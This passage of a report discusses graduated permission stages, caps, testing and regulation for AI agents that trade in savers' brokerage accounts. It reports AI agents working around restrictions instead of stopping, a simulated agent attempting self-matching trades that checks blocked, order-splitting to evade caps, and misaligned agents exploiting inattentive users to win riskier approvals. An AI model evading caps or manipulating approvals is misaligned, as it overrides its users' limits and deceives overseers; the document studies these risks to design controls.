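The approver's row could include a saver who approves only some trades. Feng and colleagues' approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and Mills writes of authorising "key steps". In the EU, a firm with that arrangement would still be managing a portfolio, so a stage called "prepare for approval" should require approval of every order.

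One agent can also be at different stages for different actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may act. Its levels progress from observing to proposing, acting after approval, acting alone within limits, and delegating to other agents. Under this approach, the saver's agent could rebalance between two funds by itself but still need approval to withdraw cash. Mills expects firms to allow more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls on high-value tasks or those important to the customer. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) adds the strength of the firm's governance as a factor.

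### What FINRA advises on agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in the oversight report it released in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January 2026, Ruppert listed six kinds of agent that brokers were exploring, ranging from agents that write software or look for fraud to agents that execute trades. He warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than ordinary supervision requires. When an agent reasons through many steps, a firm may be unable to trace or explain the result.

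The 2027 oversight report, which FINRA published in December 2026, moved from risks to practices. Almazora lists four of its suggestions:

- Give agents narrow access to the firm's systems.
- Keep them out of systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts.
- Keep detailed logs of what they do.
- Make clear who has the authority to shut them down.

FINRA was responding to fast adoption. A quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA also worried that agents could compound errors that began as hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as true.

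The second suggestion, to keep agents out of trading systems, cannot apply to an agent that trades. It fits agents that do a broker's research and paperwork much better than those that customers now connect to their accounts. A firm can still use it as a default and give an agent trading access only when it has a specific reason to.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents ran on accounts with far more permissions than any of their tasks required, because the company's identity system had no process for granting narrower ones. The system logged the agents' actions, but nobody could match the logs to the customer decisions that resulted. The paper covers one deployment, described by the people who built it, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. A trading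 agent's log has to link each order to the instruction and the data behind it.

### Five permission stages

The next table sets out stages for the saver's program. At the fourth stage, the agent trades on its own under tight limits, and its permission expires after a fixed period unless the saver renews it. At the fifth, it trades under wider limits with no end date.

| Stage | Evidence for entry | Hard limits | Who can stop it | What sends it back |
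|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reports balances and holdings correctly on test accounts | Sees only the data it needs and cannot create orders | Saver or broker, by disconnecting it | Reading or sharing other data, which ends its access |
| Recommend | Proposals fit the client in test cases, including cases with contradictory answers | Cannot create orders | Saver, by ignoring it; firm, by suspending the advice | Unsuitable proposals, or proposals based on outdated facts |
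| Prepare for approval | Prepared orders match the proposals, and the screen shows their effect on the whole account | No order leaves without the saver's approval | Saver, by refusing; firm | An order that differs from what the saver approved, or a refused trade that returns in smaller pieces |
| Act within a capped mandate | 300 independent trials without a fault, and a rehearsed shutdown | Named funds, no borrowing, caps on each trade and on the total | Saver; broker's staff who do not depend on the agent's results | Any attempt to exceed the mandate, or a material change to the agent |
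| Act continuously | A clean record under the caps, including in volatile markets | The same kinds of limit at higher levels, with automatic stops | The same people, and automatic triggers | The same events, a gap in monitoring, or a change in the saver's finances or aims |

Much of this table has a source in existing rules, but some of it is inference.

| Element | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|
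| Recommendations that fit the client | Suitability and best-interest rules | Binding on firms that advise or manage |
| Small limits at launch | Article 8 of RTS 6 | Binding on EU and UK firms that trade by algorithm |
| Automatic checks on each order | Article 15 of RTS 6; SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on the firms they cover |
| Ability to cancel all orders, and independent monitoring | RTS 6 | Binding on EU and UK firms that trade by algorithm |
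| New tests after a material change | RTS 6 | Binding, though ESMA's list of changes is guidance |
| Wider limits only after good results | FINRA's 2015 guidance | Suggestion |
| Narrow access, logs and shutdown authority | FINRA's 2027 report | Suggestion |
| A mandate with scope, limits and a way to revoke it | Mills | Recommendation to the FCA |
| The number of trials, the size of the caps, the lapse of the mandate and the return to an earlier stage | Inference | None |

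No regulator prescribes these permission stages for AI agents. The closest thing to a demotion in the binding rules is the repeated execution throttle, which keeps a system off until a designated employee restarts it. The table extends that idea by returning an agent that loses its mandate to a stage where it can still prepare orders for approval.

Not every agent needs to reach the top stage. Mills advised the FCA to develop its own supervisory AI as far as the consultant and approver levels but not to the observer level, so that people remain responsible for the key decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for full autonomy when a person's involvement would make the result worse or the agent works in a closed environment. A two-fund account that needs a few trades a year meets neither condition,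 so the saver would gain little from the fifth stage.

### What 300 clean trials prove

A firm has to decide how much evidence justifies letting an agent trade alone, but it should first define what counts as a fault. Here, a fault is any attempt to act outside the mandate, even if a check blocks it. A trade that follows the mandate but loses money is not a fault.

Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of committing a fault in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no faults in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A firm that sees 300 clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate there would be more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

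Statisticians' rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the fault rate *p* at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no faults. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* of about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the agent commits one fault in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the firm would need about 475 trials in total, with no second fault, to get back to 1%.

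The condition that trials are independent is easy to break. If the program makes the same sale in 500 accounts on one calm morning, those 500 trades are closer to one trial, because a single decision produced them all. Trials need to include conditions that could expose a fault, such as sharp price moves, missing data and savers with unusual plans.

One saver's account cannot supply this evidence, because an agent that rebalances once a month would take 25 years to make 300 trades. The firm has to combine results from many accounts or test the agent on recorded and simulated cases. The firm can make these cases difficult on purpose, but they may still leave out the problems that occur in practice.

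### What the caps add

After 300 clean trials, the agent could still commit a fault in almost one trade in a hundred. A cap on trade size limits the loss from each fault. If a fault could lose the whole $20,000 account, a 1% fault rate would mean an average loss of up to $200 per trade. With a cap of $500 a trade, the average is at most $5. To get the same $5 average without a cap, the firm would need about 12,000 clean trials to show that the fault rate was below 0.025%. These figures assume that a faulty trade loses everything, so they greatly overstate the loss from buying the wrong broad fund, but the 40-to-1 ratio between the uncapped and capped averages still holds.

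The saver's account shows how the stages and caps work together. At the read-only stage, the agent sees 200 share units worth $20,000 and a note that the saver needs $15,000 for a house deposit next year. At the next stage, it recommends moving $8,000 into bonds. It then prepares orders to sell $8,000 of shares and buy the bonds, and the saver approves both. The account now holds 120 share units at $100 and 160 bond units at $50.

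The saver then gives the agent a mandate to keep the mix near 60/40 using only those two funds. The agent may sell at most $500 in one trade and $2,000 in a month. The table shows what three faults could do if prices otherwise stay the same.

| Fault | No cap | $500 a trade | $500 a trade and $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order to sell all the share units | $12,000 sold | Blocked | Blocked |
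| The same five-unit sale, again and again | $12,000 sold | $12,000 sold in 24 trades | $2,000 sold in 4 trades |
| Selling share units and buying them back every trading day for a year, at a cost of 0.2% each time | About $4,700 lost | $250 lost | $48 lost |

The cap on each trade prevents oversized trades but not repeated ones, which the cumulative cap limits. In the second row, the saver ends up with 100 share units and an even split between shares and bonds, which is easy to correct. The third row resembles the outside agent that slowly drained a $5,000 account without triggering any of the broker's checks. A broker's ordinary limits allow for everything a customer might legitimately do, but a mandate's limits can fit a single purpose.

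Neither cap stops a slow fault, such as an agent selling $2,000 of shares every month until none are left after six months. A limit on the result would stop it. If the mandate also said that shares must not fall below half of the account, the agent would have to stop after the first month.

If the caps had applied from the beginning, the original $8,000 switch would have taken four months at $2,000 a month. If shares had then fallen by 40% after the first month, the account would have been worth $12,800 instead of $15,200, and the saver could not have paid the deposit. It was better for the saver to approve that one large trade and leave the small ones to the mandate.

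The same cap applies to later trades. If the share fund rises to $105, the agent needs to sell about $240 of shares to restore the mix, and it can sell two units without asking. If the fund reaches $120, the agent needs to sell eight units for $960, which is over the cap. Splitting the sale into two orders of $480 would evade the cap, so the agent should ask for approval of the whole sale.

An agent should also share one cap with any other agents it uses. If the saver's agent gives tasks to three others and each has its own cap of $2,000 a month, the real limit is $6,000.

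A cap on each account does little to protect the market when many accounts trade at once, so the broker also needs a limit on the total. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that agents' effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" to prevail in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants and as constrained modules that execute trades.

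### Why a new model version restarts the count

The 300 trials are evidence only about the system tested, so if the AI company replaces the model, the firm has a different system with no record. If the new version completes 100 trials without a fault, the bound on its fault rate is 3%. Adding the old version's 300 trials would lower the bound to 0.75%, but only if the two versions behave alike, which the firm still needs to find out.

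The trading rules on material changes support retesting an AI agent after such a change. Feng and colleagues reach a similar result by proposing that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. Under this proposal, giving a saver's agent access to a second broker would call for new tests even if the model stayed the same.

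If every update meant months of new trials, agents would rarely leave the lower stages. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A firm can shorten the delay by letting the old version keep acting while the new one receives the same information and only makes proposals. It can also run the new version on stored past cases, which might take an afternoon. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal for minor updates.

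None of this works unless the firm knows the model has changed. A broker controls which model versions its own in-app agents use, but an outside agent's supplier may update the model without telling the broker or the saver. The broker could require notice of updates as a condition of connecting. If it cannot get notice, the fixed end date on the fourth-stage mandate at least limits how long an unannounced version can trade.

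### An experiment with trading agents

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested how much a clean record proves about an agent. They built a simulated market and ran 1,680 sessions, each representing 12 minutes, with one of two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, as the trader. Every 60 seconds the model saw the prices on offer, its own waiting orders, its completed trades and the reason for any rejection, then decided what to do.

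The models had one of two ordinary tasks, buying 40 lots cheaply or making a market, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference. In some sessions the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The researchers also varied the pre-trade checks. One set examined each order separately, so it would reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders of 10 lots each at the same price. A stricter set was meant to close that gap by also capping the total of the agent's waiting orders.

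Neither model triggered a conduct alert on the buying task. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which the agent's new order trades with one of its own waiting orders. Such a trade looks like real activity to other traders. The table shows Sonnet's results.

| Instructions and checks | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, no checks | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
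| Task and reminder, no checks | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Task only, stricter checks | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Task and reminder, stricter checks | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The two zeros don't show whether Sonnet had learned to avoid self-matches, because the checks rejected any order that would have caused one, and did so 16 times. A firm that looked only at alerts would have seen no alerts in 60 sessions and might have moved the agent up a stage. The definition of a fault therefore has to include attempts that a check blocks.

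A similar problem can affect any pair of limits. In the simulation, one alert was set to go off when an agent's waiting orders reached three times the normal quantity on offer, but the cap stopped them at twice that quantity, so the alert could never go off.

The checks reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%, but the cumulative cap was responsible for little of that. It blocked only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, while a rule against quoting at more than two prices on the same side blocked 63. The researchers also tested simple trading scripts. One that filled its order in scheduled pieces lost almost nothing under the normal cap, but completed about 20 percentage points less of its order when they halved the cap. A firm should therefore record which limit blocked each order, so that it can loosen one that gets in the way without changing the others.

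The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku had self-matched in only 3 of 240 sessions without checks, and the reminder reduced its trading with no detectable benefit. An instruction that works on one model may not help its successor, or may make it perform worse, which is another reason to restart the count when the model is replaced.

Nandi and colleagues tested two models from one company in a market with a single product, using conduct rules they wrote themselves. Between 7 and 8% of the sessions were incomplete. The researchers also showed that a search program could find trading patterns that the rules missed, so a clean surveillance record is weak evidence on its own. A broker cannot use these results to estimate how often agents break rules in real markets, but this sort of testing is affordable, since all 1,680 sessions cost $18.60.

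### Actions that no check can read

The comparison with trading is weakest where an agent's actions are unlike orders. An order has a product, a price and a quantity in fixed fields, so a simple program can check it against a limit. An e-mail has no amount to check against a $500 cap. If the saver's agent sends the account history to the wrong person, no trading control applies, and nobody can cancel the message.

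One approach is to let agents act only through requests that software can check. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a strict version for financial firms. Compliance staff write a policy in ordinary English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and software translates it into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If an agent asks to buy 50,000 shares, for example, the system sends the order only if it can prove that the order satisfies the policy. The design relies on this check because it assumes that the AI model may be compromised.

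Rashie proposes a design but does not test a working system. He says its main weakness is the translation of rules from English, because a proof can show that an order meets the formal rule but not that the formal rule means what the staff intended. An ordinary hard block enforces a cap on one saver's trades just as well and is simpler. Formal proofs may be worth the effort when many rules interact.

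The method also works to some degree outside trading. For example, a firm can give an agent a tool that sends a standard report to addresses on a fixed list, instead of access to a general e-mail account. If an action won't fit into fields, the firm can either require approval for it or deny access.

Trading, too, has always involved relevant facts that checks can't detect. A check can confirm that an order is for $500 but not that the saver needs the money for a house. The rules address this through a suitability duty, which requires considering the customer's circumstances. The permission stages include that duty at the second stage, and the limits at later stages cannot replace it.

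### Nobody behind the agent

Knight and Citigroup paid for their own mistakes. They had capital to absorb the losses and licences they wanted to keep, while an AI agent has neither. Mills notes that, according to the Law Commission, AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The agent's developer may have plenty of money but be outside the regulatory perimeter. Guda and colleagues point out that the revised model risk guidance for American banking, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

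The trading rules avoid the same problem with algorithms by putting the duties on a firm. That solution also works for any agent that acts through a firm with capital and a licence, because the firm can choose the agent's permission stage and is accountable for its own controls. It does not work for an agent that manages a person's files or messages on a home computer, where the person can still use stages but bears the losses alone. Mills mentions that insurers have begun to offer cover for AI, which might eventually provide some of the protection that a broker's capital does.

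### Agents that look for another route

Knight's router sent millions of unwanted orders, but it would not have looked for another way to the market if someone had blocked them. Some AI agents do look for a way around a block. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models, in evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

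An AI agent needs two sets of trading rules because it combines a program's speed with a human trader's flexibility. The rules on testing and capacity assume a program that follows its code, even when the code is wrong. Regulators had human traders in mind when they wrote the rules on overriding hard blocks, since traders want their orders to go through and can think of ways around a block.

The caps have to be in the broker's systems, where the agent cannot edit them. The agent should hold no passwords that would let it get around them, which is another reason for FINRA's advice on narrow access. If the agent does find a workaround, the broker should treat it as a fault and move the agent back a stage, even if the result is harmless.

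These measures cover only the routes that one firm controls. If the saver connects the same agent to two brokers, each with a cap of $2,000 a month, the agent can sell $4,000 a month, and neither broker can see the total. An investment firm has to track its own total across exchanges, but nobody has to do this for a saver's agent across brokers. The saver could connect the agent to only one account, or Mills's proposed standards for agents' mandates could eventually let one set of limits apply to the agent across firms.

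Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could also gain authority by legitimate means, exploiting an inattentive user to gradually win approval for riskier actions. Since people often approve requests without reading them, a long run of approvals should not count as evidence that an agent is ready for the next stage. That evidence should come from tests and logs checked by someone other than the agent and its inattentive user.
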